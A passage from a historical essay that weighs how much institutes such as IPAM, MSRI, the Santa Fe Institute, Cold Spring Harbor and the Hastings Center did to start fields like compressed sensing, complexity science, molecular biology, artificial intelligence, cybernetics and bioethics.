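The programme has a stronger claim to credit for the work that followed. In October Candès and Tao (2004) finished *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, which extended the theory to other kinds of random measurement and to images that are only approximately simple. According to the references in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, a later paper by the same three men, they submitted two more papers in November and December. One of these set out a condition on the measurements that a lot of later work relies on.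 In July Candès had already described some of the extensions as "in progress", so he and his colleagues would have written at least part of this work without the programme.

In an August 2025 post, Tao said that his conversations with Candès and Romberg at the programme led to "several foundational papers". The dates support this for the later papers but not for the first. Tao was defending IPAM when he wrote the post. The government had just suspended IPAM's funding, and he had become its director of special projects a month earlier.

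David Donoho of Stanford University, who had taught Candès, had reached much of the theory by a different route. In an autobiographical essay for the Shaw Prize, he describes working in oil exploration after university, where engineers were already recovering clear signals from very incomplete measurements by choosing the smallest total. He spent much of the next two decades proving when and why this worked. He credits Candès and Tao with "dramatically stronger guarantees" in 2004, the same year he wrote *Compressed Sensing*, the paper that gave the field its name. A similar field would probably have formed around him without the IPAM programme, and perhaps even without Candès and Tao.

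Norman Matloff, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of California, Davis, thinks the usual story gives the theorists too much credit. Tao wrote in *I'm an award-winning mathematician. Trump just cut my funding* (2025) that his research at IPAM helped lead to the algorithms that cut MRI scan times by a factor of up to ten. In Compact, Matloff called that "a stretch" and pointed out that the patents went to Donoho and Stanford. He was wrong to object that the theory requires most of an image's patterns to have a strength of exactly zero, which is never true in practice, because Candès and Tao's October paper covers patterns that are merely weak.

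Tao concedes that researchers in medical imaging and other fields had found similar algorithms by experiment, some of them decades before his own work, but argues that the theorems added clarity, generality and trust. Donoho agrees, saying that isolated experiments had already produced faster scans but MRI researchers did not know how far to rely on them until the theorems appeared. In 2009 doctors and engineers at Stanford's children's hospital cut some scans from 8 minutes to 70 seconds, and in 2017 American regulators approved faster machines from Siemens and General Electric. Donoho wrote this for a briefing to Congress on the value of federally funded mathematics, so he too had a reason to emphasise the theorems' importance.

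Slides by Antun and Colbrook describe the flip test, which suggests that the original theorems explain only part of the success. The theorems allow the important patterns to be anywhere in the list. To check whether their position matters, researchers take a real image, reverse the order of its patterns, measure and reconstruct the scrambled version, and then reverse the order back. If only simplicity mattered, the result would be as good as before. It is often much worse, because the method also depends on where the important patterns in real images tend to lie.

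IPAM deserves a modest share of the credit for compressed sensing. The key work had begun elsewhere, the three men had already met, and the programme gave them an autumn to extend a theorem they had already proved.

### The Jones polynomial

The Mathematical Sciences Research Institute (MSRI) in Berkeley, now called SLMath, ran two year-long programmes in 1984–85. One was on low-dimensional topology, which includes the study of knots, and the other was on operator algebras, systems of infinite matrices that von Neumann helped invent for quantum mechanics. The Jones polynomial connects these two subjects, so it looks like good evidence for putting them in one building.

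To a mathematician, a knot is a closed loop of string. Two very different drawings can show the same knot, and it can be hard to tell whether they do. Topologists therefore look for something they can calculate from a drawing that is the same for every drawing of one knot. James Alexander, later one of Flexner's first professors, found such a polynomial in the 1920s. It is t − 1 + t⁻¹ for the trefoil, the simplest knot, and also for the trefoil's mirror image. The Jones polynomial is t + t³ − t⁴ for one of them and t⁻¹ + t⁻³ − t⁻⁴ for the other, which proves that nobody can turn one into the other without cutting the string.

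Vaughan Jones, a mathematician at the University of Pennsylvania, discovered his knot polynomial unexpectedly while working on operator algebras. He had found elements in these algebras that obeyed rules very like those for braiding strands of string, and in May 1984 he went to New York to discuss them with Joan Birman, an expert on braids at Columbia University. If you join the top ends of a braid to the bottom ends, you get a knot or several linked loops. A theorem by Andrei Markov lists the ways to change the braid without changing the knot. Jones already had a way of assigning a number to each element of his algebras, and after a small correction, that number stayed the same under all of Markov's changes. He had his polynomial by the end of May, before MSRI's programmes started in the autumn.

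News of Jones's result spread quickly without MSRI's help. In late September and early October, four groups sent the American Mathematical Society's *Bulletin* the same generalisation of it within a few days of each other. Some of them were at universities across the country from Berkeley. The editors had the four groups publish together. Two mathematicians in Poland had also found the generalisation, but their letter arrived too late.

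Jones spent that year at MSRI, where he could talk to topologists and operator algebraists every day, and the following year he became a professor at Berkeley. The programmes probably helped the two groups learn each other's subjects, which they had to do for the discovery to become a field. It did become one, and by 1987 topologists had used the polynomial to settle nineteenth-century conjectures about knots. But the decisive meeting required only a mathematician who knew whom to ask and a trip from Philadelphia to New York, which a grant to one person would have covered.

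### Counting what visitors produce

These programmes are well known because they led to new work. People don't talk about the programmes whose visitors wrote the same papers they would have written at home. IPAM normally runs two long programmes a year, so Tao had about fifty to choose from when he picked the one from 2004.

Prizes also can't show whether a programme was necessary for the work. The American Institute of Mathematics in California invites teams of four to six people to spend a week together on one problem, usually in several successive years. AIM (2026) gave its 2025 Alexanderson Award to six members of one such team, who work on the links between geometry and number theory. The award shows that a team this size can do excellent work for the price of a few weeks' board and lodging, but the six might have done the same work by email.

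The same institute also runs week-long workshops for people who share an interest but have seldom worked together. Its organisers hope to start collaborations that will continue afterwards, and don't expect anyone to solve the problems that week. An evaluator could count how many pairs of participants who had never written a paper together did so in the next five years.

The number of participants who later wrote papers together would mean little without a comparison. Oberwolfach, for example, invites its participants, and the people organisers choose are already more likely than others to write together. A fairer comparison would use workshop proposals that an institute's board nearly accepted. Their organisers had also listed people who ought to meet, and an evaluator could check how many of those people wrote together anyway.

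## Did the Santa Fe Institute found complexity science?

Unlike the mathematicians who gathered in Berkeley and Princeton, the founders of the Santa Fe Institute, in New Mexico, wanted an institute before they had agreed on what it should study. They settled on what they called the science of complexity, and many people now think of the institute and the subject as almost the same thing.

### What complexity scientists study

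Complexity scientists study systems with many interacting parts, such as ecosystems, cities, epidemics and financial markets. These systems often behave in ways that are hard to work out from any one part, which researchers call emergence. For example, a traffic jam can travel backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards.

Cellular automata are a simple illustration. One starts from a row of white squares with a single black square in the middle. In each new row, a square is black if exactly one of the two squares diagonally above it is black, and white otherwise. The second row has two black squares, the third has two that are further apart, and the fourth has four. After a hundred rows, the black squares form triangles inside triangles. Another equally short rule gives a pattern so irregular that its middle column passes many tests for randomness. In *My Part in an Origin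 Story*, Stephen Wolfram recalls being surprised by results like these when he began running such rules on a computer in the early 1980s, as a young physicist.

Many of the equations for such systems are nonlinear, so doubling a cause does not simply double its effect. People can rarely solve them by hand, so complexity scientists mostly run simulations. Some of the founders also hoped to show that cells, markets and cities obey the same general laws. If they do, complexity is a science of its own; otherwise it is a set of methods used in many sciences.

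### From Los Alamos to a convent

In 1982 George Cowan, a chemist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, began weekly meetings with senior colleagues about a new kind of institute. It would train doctoral students, have no departments and study problems that fell between disciplines. Funding was part of the reason, according to German's *Conception to birth*, a history on the institute's own website. A physicist and a biologist who wanted to work together had to ask one department or the other for money. Murray Gell-Mann, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on particle physics, soon joined.

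The founders held two workshops in autumn 1984, in a meeting room borrowed from Santa Fe's School for Advanced Research. The MacArthur and Carnegie foundations paid $50,000 for them, and about 60 people came. German dates the workshops to late October and early November, but Wolfram, who still has his notes and the seating chart, dates the first to 5 and 6 October.

The founders had chosen the guests first and then asked what interested them. Wolfram, who was 25 and then at the Institute for Advanced Study, remembers everyone wanting a share for their favourite field. He asked what they would do if they raised only a few million dollars instead of two billion (hundreds of millions in the version he wrote for the institute's press). Cowan asked what he would suggest, and Wolfram proposed a general theory of complex systems. The founders may already have favoured the idea, since the word "complexity"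 appeared throughout the invitation papers.

The founders hoped to raise nearly as much money as Wolfram remembers. A 1984 vision statement put the necessary endowment at about $250 million, and Gell-Mann wanted $300 million. The sociologist Li Vigni (2025, *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent*) found a $230 million plan in the archives. It set aside $80 million for forty professorial chairs, $60 million to hire a hundred scientists and $20 million for laboratories, offices and seminar rooms. The institute's entire budget was $83,000 in 1985 and $97,000 in 1986.

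Cowan knew the head of research at the US Department of Energy from a White House advisory council, and the department agreed to give $250,000 a year for four years. The National Science Foundation matched this after a former governor of New Mexico asked its director over dinner how it could support anything new when its reviewers only backed research they already knew. The bank Citicorp then promised $1 million over four years for work on economics. Together, the three commitments came to about $750,000 a year, and by 1988 the budget had passed $1 million.

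The institute moved into a rented convent in 1987. It tried to set up formal research networks on subjects such as immunology and protein structure, but none was fully established. David Pines, a physicist and co-founder, told German, "We had our own personal networks, period." The founders dropped their plan for a graduate university only after Edward Knapp became president in 1991.

### The house on the hill

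The institute's first bylaws allowed it to run laboratories. Gell-Mann expected experiments to be one of the main differences between Santa Fe and the Institute for Advanced Study. But Cowan then gave money for a mansion in a wealthy residential district, and the institute moved there in 1994. Neighbours had complained about traffic and worried about who might buy the house if the institute went broke. The town allowed the purchase on condition that there be no laboratories or student dormitories. Bruce Abell, a vice-president, assured officials that "the only experiments are conducted on whiteboards and computers".

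Li Vigni thinks that the building helped make complexity science a simulation-based field, because other institutes copied Santa Fe. He may overstate the neighbours' influence. Daniel Stein, an early postdoctoral researcher there, told him that an experimental programme would have cost far more than the founders could raise, and that the house merely ended the debate. The founders had also been keen on supercomputers from their first meetings. The conditions probably ruled out experiments that the institute could not have afforded for years anyway. They still apply now that it has more money, and they prevent the best-known institute for complexity from housing its students on its site.

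### Who works there now

The institute has a small resident faculty, some postdoctoral researchers, and a much larger external faculty whose main jobs are elsewhere, according to The Conversation's *Santa Fe Institute*. Most external members spend only a few weeks a year there. Even full-time resident professors have five-year terms rather than permanent posts like Princeton's. More than 125 people applied to become resident professors in 2025, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *A Message from SFI Vice President for Science*. The institute grants no degrees, according to SHARE New Mexico's *Santa Fe Institute*, but it runs summer schools. More than a thousand students attended the main one between 1988 and 2010.

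The institute spent $17.0 million in 2024, about $8 million of it on salaries, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Santa Fe Institute*. It had net assets of $84.4 million. The founders wanted $250 million in 1984, which is about $750 million in 2024 prices, or roughly nine times as much.

The Santa Fe Institute depends mainly on gifts, which vary a lot. Contributions rose from $7.5 million in 2023 to $47.3 million in 2024. The institute ran a deficit in three of the six years from 2019 to 2024, though a few large gifts more than covered the losses. Grant reported in *Santa Fe Institute hits hard times* that it cut back in 2008 because its managers expected donations to fall. Promising permanent salaries would be risky with such uneven income.

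### Economics with a bank's money

Citicorp had lost heavily on loans to Latin America, and its chief executive, John Reed, wanted to know why the bank's economists had not seen the trouble coming. In 1986 he happened to meet Robert McCormick Adams, one of the institute's trustees, at the Russell Sage Foundation. Their meeting led to a two-week workshop in 1987, where ten economists and ten scientists connected with the institute explained their subjects to each other. The economist Kenneth Arrow and the physicist Philip Anderson, both Nobel laureates, ran the workshop. Reed then paid for a programme under W. Brian Arthur, a Stanford economist, who became the institute's first resident fellow.

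One of Arthur's best-known models takes its name from El Farol, a bar near the convent. Every week 100 people decide whether to go, and they enjoy it only if fewer than 60 turn up. Economists usually assume that people form the correct forecast, but here no shared forecast can be correct. If everyone expects 30 people, all 100 will go, and if everyone expects 90, nobody will. Arthur gave each simulated person several rules of thumb, such as "the same as last week", and had them follow whichever had worked best so far. Attendance kept fluctuating but averaged about 60.

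Arthur and several colleagues applied the same approach to a simulated stock market, whose traders kept testing and replacing their forecasting rules. Prices stayed close to what standard theory predicts when the traders revised their rules slowly, but there were bubbles and crashes when they revised them quickly.

Some of the ideas came from elsewhere. Arthur had worked for years on why a technology with an early lead can beat a better one, and had drafted his main paper on it by 1983. The simulated traders improved their rules with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best rules, combines parts of them and makes random changes. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, had published that method in 1975. But Arthur was an economist in California, so the two would probably not have built a simulated stock market together if the institute had not brought them to Santa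 Fe.

Complexity economics is the institute's best claim to have started something. The economists and physicists had no other regular meeting place, and the new models came after the workshop. German writes that the programme continues and that people often cite complexity economics as a remedy for the failings of traditional theory. It remains a minority approach, though, and most economists are still trained in traditional theory.

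### Artificial life

Christopher Langton, who wanted to study life by building it in software, organised the first workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos in September 1987, with the Santa Fe Institute as a sponsor. Decades earlier, von Neumann had designed a cellular automaton that could copy itself. Langton later moved to the institute and led work there on Swarm, a program that let scientists build simulations without writing everything from scratch.

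The most striking early result came from Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware. His program Tierra began with a single string of 80 instructions that copied itself, and the computer introduced occasional errors. Strings of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They were too short to copy themselves, so they ran their neighbours' copying instructions. Ray had not written these parasites into the program. He built Tierra in Delaware and then brought it to New Mexico, where he found people who wanted to talk about it.

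Artificial life still has its own journal and conferences. The institute gave the field an early home and some money, but Langton had the idea before he worked there, and he was already at Los Alamos, less than an hour's drive away.

### Networks and scaling

At its thirtieth anniversary, the Santa Fe Institute listed the fields to which its scientists had made "foundational contributions". The list includes network theory and also information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, before the institute existed. To say that scientists contributed to a field's foundations is a weaker claim than to say they started it, and the history of network research shows the difference.

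Two papers set off the boom in network research, and both came from universities. In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz, at Cornell, showed that a few random shortcuts make any two members of a large network only a few steps apart, even when most links are between neighbours. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, at Notre Dame, explained that some networks have a few members with huge numbers of links because newcomers prefer to connect to those that already have many. Researchers at the institute joined in soon afterwards. Watts spent time there, and Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan, who both had positions there, developed a way to find the communities inside a network.

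The institute did more for research on scaling. Biologists had known since the 1930s that an animal's energy use goes up as its weight to the power of ¾, so an animal 16 times as heavy uses only about 8 times as much energy. Geoffrey West, a physicist at Los Alamos, was looking for the reason, and so were the ecologist James Brown and his student Brian Enquist at the University of New Mexico in Albuquerque. The institute put them in touch in the mid-1990s, and they met there regularly.

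Their explanation starts from the blood vessels. They assumed that the smallest vessels are the same size in every mammal, so energy use is proportional to their number, N. They also assumed that the vessels keep the same total cross-section each time they branch, so the main artery's cross-section is proportional to N too. The artery has to span the body, whose length is proportional to the cube root of N because each of the smallest vessels serves its own small volume. Multiplying cross-section by length gives a blood volume proportional to N × N^(1/3), which is N^(4/3). Blood makes up about the same share of every mammal's weight, so weight is also proportional to N^(4/3), and energy use is therefore proportional to weight^(3/4).

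Biologists still argue about the assumptions and whether ¾ is the right number for all animals. West and other colleagues later looked for similar rules in cities and found that wages per person are about 9 per cent higher in a city twice the size. Economists had long known that wages are higher in big cities, but the single rule for cities of all sizes was new.

West, Brown and Enquist had begun their work before they met, and they lived within two hours' drive of each other, so they might have met at a conference anyway. But Brown and West published in different journals and had each looked for a partner without finding one, so the introduction probably helped a good deal. Anyone who knew both groups and had a room for them to meet in could have made it without a residential institute.

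### "Fact-free science"

In 1995 the journalist John Horgan attacked the institute in a Scientific American article, "From Complexity to Perplexity". He wrote that even some people connected with it had begun to worry about the gap between its rhetoric and its results. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist and former trustee of the institute, complained of "tremendous hype". The British biologist John Maynard Smith, who had made two week-long visits, called artificial life "basically a fact-free science" and said that nobody else had mentioned a fact during his last visit.

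Maynard Smith had done as much as anyone to bring mathematics into evolutionary biology, so he was not hostile to theory. But his remark was about artificial life, and two weeks is a short time to judge a whole institute. Other visitors had similar complaints. After a workshop on the American Southwest, an archaeologist wrote to Gell-Mann that the organisers seemed to assume archaeologists could learn about complexity only from the institute's experts.

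Some fellows replied that there was a lot to be proud of. The board took the criticism more seriously. According to Li Vigni's *Complexity sciences*, the board removed some people and officially gave up the search for a general theory of complex systems. The institute's scientists turned to narrower theories about particular subjects such as ageing, contagion and the growth of cities. Ellen Goldberg, a microbiologist who became president in 1996, encouraged work with experimenters. In that year's advertisement for postdoctoral researchers, the institute promised special consideration to people whose projects included experiments or data collection, which they would have to do elsewhere.

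Some later work could be tested against evidence, which Maynard Smith had found lacking. A team with members from the University of Arizona, the Brookings Institution and the institute simulated an Arizona valley that its farmers had abandoned by about 1300. They estimated each year's harvest from tree rings and let simulated households move, grow or die out accordingly. Archaeologists could check the model against the valley's ruins. The simulated population rose and fell much as the real one had, but a smaller group could have stayed in the valley, so bad harvests alone did not explain why everyone left.

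The institute could change direction within about a year because it had few long-term staff and could let go of anyone whose career depended on the general theory. Princeton's permanent professors had been able to close von Neumann's computer project, but nobody could dismiss them.

### One field or many?

Researchers in every branch of complexity science would cite the founders' general theory, so it would show up in the references of their papers. Grauwin, Beslon and colleagues (2012), in *Complex Systems Science*, looked for it there. They collected 215,305 papers that used terms such as "self-organisation", "chaos" or "complex network", and linked papers that had references in common. Two papers with 20 references each, 5 of them shared, would get a link score of 0.25. They then used a computer to find groups of closely linked papers, using a measure that Newman and Girvan proposed.

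The groups shared no central theory. The work that linked the most groups was *Numerical Recipes*, a handbook of computer routines, followed by Shannon's paper on information theory and a 1953 paper on simulation co-written by Nicholas Metropolis, one of the institute's founders. Next came books on self-organisation, the appearance of large patterns, such as the stripes on an animal's skin, from local interactions without central control. Yet the groups working on self-organisation in biology, chemistry and physics had drifted apart, and no reference was among the ten most used in every group.

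Grauwin and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the citations to the best-known papers announcing universal laws came from theorists who built models themselves. Albert and Barabási's review of networks was the most cited work of 2000 to 2008, but it linked only two groups. Biologists and computer scientists who worked together usually shared a tool. For example, papers that analysed data from DNA chips made up 2.3 per cent of the papers on neural networks but provided 46 per cent of the links between that subject and biology.

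The study has weaknesses. About 40 per cent of the papers were included only because they contained "control" and a word beginning with "complex", and most of those were ordinary biology. They ended up at the edges of the map, so they probably had little effect on the result. The data also stop in 2008. But the researchers worked mostly at complexity institutes in France and had no obvious reason to want this result.

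Other evidence supports this. Li Vigni interviewed 170 people, visited about a dozen institutes, and concluded that complexity science is a shared platform for people from different specialties, who use the same tools and meeting places but keep their posts and reputations in physics, biology or economics. Doctoral programmes in complexity are rare. Young researchers who have spent time at such an institute can struggle to find a permanent job, since they have to persuade a physics department that their work is physics. Shin, Soen and colleagues (2019), in *Influence Flowers of Academic Entities*, traced citations to and from the Santa Fe Institute's papers for 1988 to 2008. The papers drew most heavily on ecology and genetics, while the work they influenced was largely in computing. Some of that may reflect how fast computer scientists were publishing.

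### How much of it started in Santa Fe?

Much of the key work began elsewhere. Grégoire Nicolis and Ilya Prigogine, working in Brussels, published their book on self-organisation in 1977. In 1987 Per Bak and two colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory proposed that systems such as sandpiles naturally build up to the point where avalanches of every size occur. Their paper was the most cited in Grauwin and colleagues' whole collection. The best evidence that the institute founded the field is Stuart Kauffman's *The Origins of Order* (1993), the fifth most important link between groups. Kauffman was at the institute when he finished it, but the book grew out of work he had published in 1969 on networks of genes that switch each other on and off.

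Physicists were already meeting too. Los Alamos had a Center for Nonlinear Studies, and in 1983 Wolfram helped run the first conference on cellular automata there. Cowan asked him to direct research at Santa Fe, but he started his own centre at the University of Illinois instead. It opened in 1986 with its own journal. If the Santa Fe Institute had failed, America would still have had at least one centre for the subject, though Wolfram soon tired of raising money for his and left to build his software company.

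Historians disagree about whether any institute was needed. Sam Schweber and Matthias Wächter treat complexity science as part of a revolution that computers brought to many sciences, and Franck Varenne gives much of the credit to the cheap personal computers that reached laboratories in the 1980s. Li Vigni objects that computers made simulation possible but did not determine who would use it or for what. Both sides can be right. Even without an institute, cheap computers would have led biologists and economists to run simulations, but they might not have thought of themselves as working on the same subject.

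The institute's largest contribution was to give that subject a name, a set of methods and a public. Its summer schools taught the methods to people who later worked in other countries, and popular books made it famous. By 2010 there were about sixty complexity institutes around the world. The model was cheap to copy because a new institute needed little more than offices and computers. But not all of them were influenced by Santa Fe. Some were older, and researchers at the Max Planck institute for complex systems in Dresden often hadn't heard of Santa Fe or didn't think much of it. Li Vigni suspects the number of institutes has since begun to fall.

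Nobody can yet say whether the field would outlast the institute, because the institute is still open. Network research and agent-based simulation, in which a program follows many individuals who each obey their own rules, are now established in universities and would survive, but the idea that they belong to one science might not. The 1987 economics workshop is the clearest case of people starting something together that they would not have started apart, and it took place while the institute was renting a convent and had not yet appointed any resident fellows.

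## How did other fields start, with and without an institute?

Economists and physicists met in Santa Fe for two weeks in 1987. Molecular biologists trained newcomers in a three-week summer course, and the founders of artificial intelligence met for a single summer. Cyberneticians met for a total of about twenty days over seven years. Bioethicists had two institutes almost from the start, and ecologists have a centre where nearly everyone is a visitor. Molecular biology, artificial intelligence and bioethics are now ordinary university subjects, but few American universities teach cybernetics.

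### The phage course

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. In the 1940s biologists did not know how living things copy their genes, and Max Delbrück, a German physicist who had turned to biology, thought studying phages was the simplest way to find out. A single phage infects a bacterium, and half an hour later about 200 come out.

Delbrück taught at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, Tennessee. From 1941 he spent most summers at Cold Spring Harbor, a biological laboratory on Long Island, New York, often with Salvador Luria, an Italian biologist. Hardly anyone else knew their methods, so in 1945 Delbrück offered a course. It ran from 23 July to 11 August, according to the annual report of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1945). With two assistants, he taught six students, who spent three half-days a week on experiments and another three interpreting the results. Applicants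 had to take a test on arithmetic with large numbers, basic calculus and exponential functions.

Students needed the mathematics for experiments such as one-step growth. A student mixed phages with bacteria, gave them a few minutes to attach, and then diluted the mixture so heavily that new phages would rarely meet another bacterium. Every few minutes the student spread a sample on a plate covered with bacteria. Each phage or infected bacterium left a clear spot where the cells around it had died. If the count stayed at 100 spots for the first twenty minutes and then rose to 20,000, each infected bacterium had released about 200 phages.

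The course cost little to run. Cold Spring Harbor had a year-round staff of nine, including a handyman and an animal caretaker, and it held the course in a building that wartime researchers had left in February. Students paid tuition. Lark (2015), later a geneticist at the University of Utah, remembers asking for a job to cover the fee. The laboratory had none, but the instructor gave him a place. The physicist Leo Szilard had sent Lark there and suggested a summer course in California as an alternative.

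The phage course ran every summer for 26 years, and more than 400 people took it. About 130 people attended the first ten courses, and at least 30 of them became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993). But people who spend three weeks of their summer studying phages are already interested in them, and Delbrück's biographer claims only that the course must have confirmed that interest.

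Phage research also had its first landmark before the course began. Luria wanted to know whether phages make some bacteria resistant or whether a few bacteria have already mutated before any phage arrives. He and Delbrück grew many separate cultures and exposed each one to phages. If phages caused resistance, every culture should have had roughly the same number of survivors. Instead, a few cultures had far more than the rest, as expected if mutations come first, because an early mutant has time to leave many descendants. Luria had put the idea in a letter, and Delbrück sent back the full mathematical theory two weeks later, according to the National Academy of Sciences. They published in 1943.

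The course gave this small group recruits who could all do the same experiments. In 1944, Delbrück had also persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on the same seven phages and one strain of bacterium so that they could compare results, an agreement that cost no money. He began holding phage meetings in Nashville in 1947, with eight people. The meetings moved to Cold Spring Harbor in 1950 and eventually drew hundreds.

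Most students did their later work elsewhere. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1968) claimed in its annual report that many distinguished biologists had "learned what was important to do, and went back home to do so". The laboratory had reason to describe its courses that way, but some examples support the claim. Herman Kalckar, one of the first six students, later took Luria's student James Watson into his laboratory in Copenhagen. Watson soon moved to Cambridge, where he and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA.

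Permanent posts contributed too. Alfred Hershey, who had studied phages in St Louis for years, joined a genetics department on the Cold Spring Harbor site in 1950. Two years later he and Martha Chase did an experiment that helped convince biologists that genes are made of DNA.

Maloy (2024), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, credits the courses with helping to spin off molecular biology. That is fair, because the field also grew out of the work of two groups that didn't need the courses. British physicists used X-rays to find the shapes of large molecules, and chemists at the Rockefeller Institute in New York were the first to show, in 1944, that DNA could carry hereditary traits.

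Molecular biologists were wary of making any of this permanent. For years they used Cold Spring Harbor's annual symposium as their professional meeting. When some of them proposed a formal society, others objected that it would soon become rigid and prop up outdated fields, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1969). The laboratory's managers had similar doubts about their own summer courses, and the last phage course was in 1970. But the format survived, and Cold Spring Harbor now runs 30 advanced courses with visiting instructors, according to *Ten Years of the Synthetic Biology Summer Course at Cold Spring Harbor*. It added one on synthetic biology in 2013, two years after someone suggested it at the end of a conference in China.

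### One summer at Dartmouth

In 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, and three colleagues proposed a summer project on making machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They thought they could make "a significant advance" if "a carefully selected group of scientists work on it together for a summer" (quoted in The Dartmouth's *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs*, 2006). They asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 and got $7,500, less than $90,000 in 2024 prices.

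The Dartmouth project on artificial intelligence ran for about six weeks in 1956. About twenty people came at some point, but only John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed for most of it. McCarthy later said that people had stuck to the ideas they brought with them and exchanged very little. The most advanced work presented was a program that proved theorems in logic, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had designed in California and Pittsburgh before the summer began.

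The term "artificial intelligence" was already in the title of the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer meeting, although The Dartmouth (2023), the college's student newspaper, reports that scientists coined it at the meeting. Three of the proposers, McCarthy, Minsky and Claude Shannon, had known each other for years. So neither the name nor the main friendships depended on the meeting, though it did bring Newell and Simon together with people working on similar problems.

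In 1958, Newell and Simon organised a summer seminar for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) that was more like the phage course. Minsky was among the assistants. Seven staff taught 20 social scientists how to simulate human thinking on a computer, according to SSRC's *Simulating Cognition*.

Artificial intelligence had no residential institute of its own in those years. McCarthy and Minsky started a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), McCarthy later built another at Stanford, and Newell and Simon stayed in Pittsburgh. All four had university posts and doctoral students, and from the early 1960s the US Defense Department gave them a great deal of money. If the Rockefeller Foundation had turned McCarthy down, the same people would probably have built the same laboratories, perhaps under a different name.

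### Did cybernetics fade for want of a home?

McCarthy admitted that he chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to keep his distance from cybernetics, the study of how machines, animals and societies regulate themselves by feedback. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on when a room is colder than its setting, and the warming room then makes it switch the heating off. In 1943 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, and two co-authors argued that purposeful behaviour in animals works in a similar way. One co-author, Julian Bigelow, later became the chief engineer of von Neumann's computer at Princeton. Also in 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of a network of nerve cells.

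The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation paid for ten conferences on these ideas between 1946 and 1953, at McCulloch's initiative, according to History of Information's *The Macy Conferences on Cybernetics Occur*. About twenty regular members and a few guests met for two or three days at a time. They included von Neumann, Wiener and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. The first five were by all accounts the liveliest, but they left no published proceedings, according to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, so people who had not attended could learn little from them.

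People often call the Macy conferences the birthplace of cybernetics. Whitaker (2003) set out to rebut that "mythology" in *The Macy Conferences*. The two founding papers came out three years before the first conference, which supports his view.

After the cybernetics conferences stopped, Heinz von Foerster, who had edited their proceedings, founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois in 1958. It was the main American centre for cybernetics until the early 1970s, with frequent foreign visitors and its own doctoral students. Then Congress stopped the armed forces from paying for research without a military purpose, which cut off the laboratory's money. Von Foerster retired in 1976.

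Umpleby (2008), in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*, reports that cybernetics programmes at other universities also usually closed when their founders retired or died. He was a student at the Illinois laboratory and later president of the American Society for Cybernetics, so he writes as an insider who wishes the field had done better. He says it declined mainly because participants in the Macy conferences went back to their own disciplines, which often saw cybernetics as a threat, and because cyberneticians never agreed on the fundamentals.

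An institute could have helped with the first problem by paying people outside their departments, but probably not much with the second. The American Society for Cybernetics split into two rival organisations for a few years in the 1970s, and usually had fewer than 400 members after they reunited. In 1987 its members decided to concentrate on "second-order" cybernetics, which treats the observer as part of the system, and membership fell to about a hundred.

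Cyberneticians also tried working without a shared location. For three years in the late 1970s, a government grant let them hold discussions across the United States and Europe through an early form of email. When the grant ran out, their universities would not pay the telephone charges.

The ideas of cybernetics fared better than its name. Engineers use feedback control everywhere, family therapists took up Bateson's ideas, and McCulloch and Pitts's model is an ancestor of today's neural networks. Mead said in 1968 that "the whole thing fragmented", but researchers in most of the fragments had more colleagues and money in their new departments than cybernetics could have offered. The break-up also meant that later researchers had to reinvent things. Umpleby notes that scientists at Santa Fe rarely refer to the work on cybernetics.

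A lack of jobs probably hurt cybernetics more than the lack of a building. Like the cyberneticists, the people at the Dartmouth AI workshop had not agreed on fundamentals, but their students could get posts in computer science.

### Bioethics and its two institutes

Bioethicists study moral questions in medicine and biology, such as who should get a scarce treatment and when doctors may experiment on patients. American doctors used to think such questions were theirs to decide. In the 1960s heart transplants, kidney dialysis and scandals over medical experiments made that view harder to defend, and scientists, theologians and philosophers held conferences on these questions for a decade. The theologian James Gustafson, quoted in Open Philanthropy's notes on how the field began, wrote that conferences could define a disagreement but that resolving it, even in part, would take long-term work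 at universities or centres.

Daniel Callahan, a philosopher, and Willard Gaylin, a psychiatrist, founded the first such centre in 1969. Callahan recalls in an essay for The Hastings Center that it started on the second floor of his house in Hastings-on-Hudson, near New York City, and that neither man had ever raised money or run an organisation. They expected to employ four or five staff and spend less than $500,000 a year. By the end of the 1970s they had 15 staff and a budget of nearly $1 million.

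In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation gave Georgetown University in Washington $1.35 million, about $10 million in 2024 prices, to start the second centre, now called the Kennedy Institute of Ethics. Six months later, in a letter from the Joseph P. Kennedy, Jr. Foundation (1972), Sargent Shriver reported that five scholars were already working in rented rooms next to the campus. The new building was still years from completion. Shriver wanted money for four more scholars, at $25,000 a year each. He explained that four of the first five were Roman Catholics because the institute had started with the people it could reach. He also wondered whether it was "premature to speak of there being a field".

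Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. It built a large library and began an encyclopedia of bioethics. The Hastings Center published what became the field's leading journal and held summer workshops that gave many people their first systematic introduction to bioethics. Several of its early staff went on to lead other centres.

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, both connected with the Kennedy Institute, wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), which became the standard textbook. While working on it, Beauchamp drafted the Belmont Report, the US government's statement of ethical principles for research on people.

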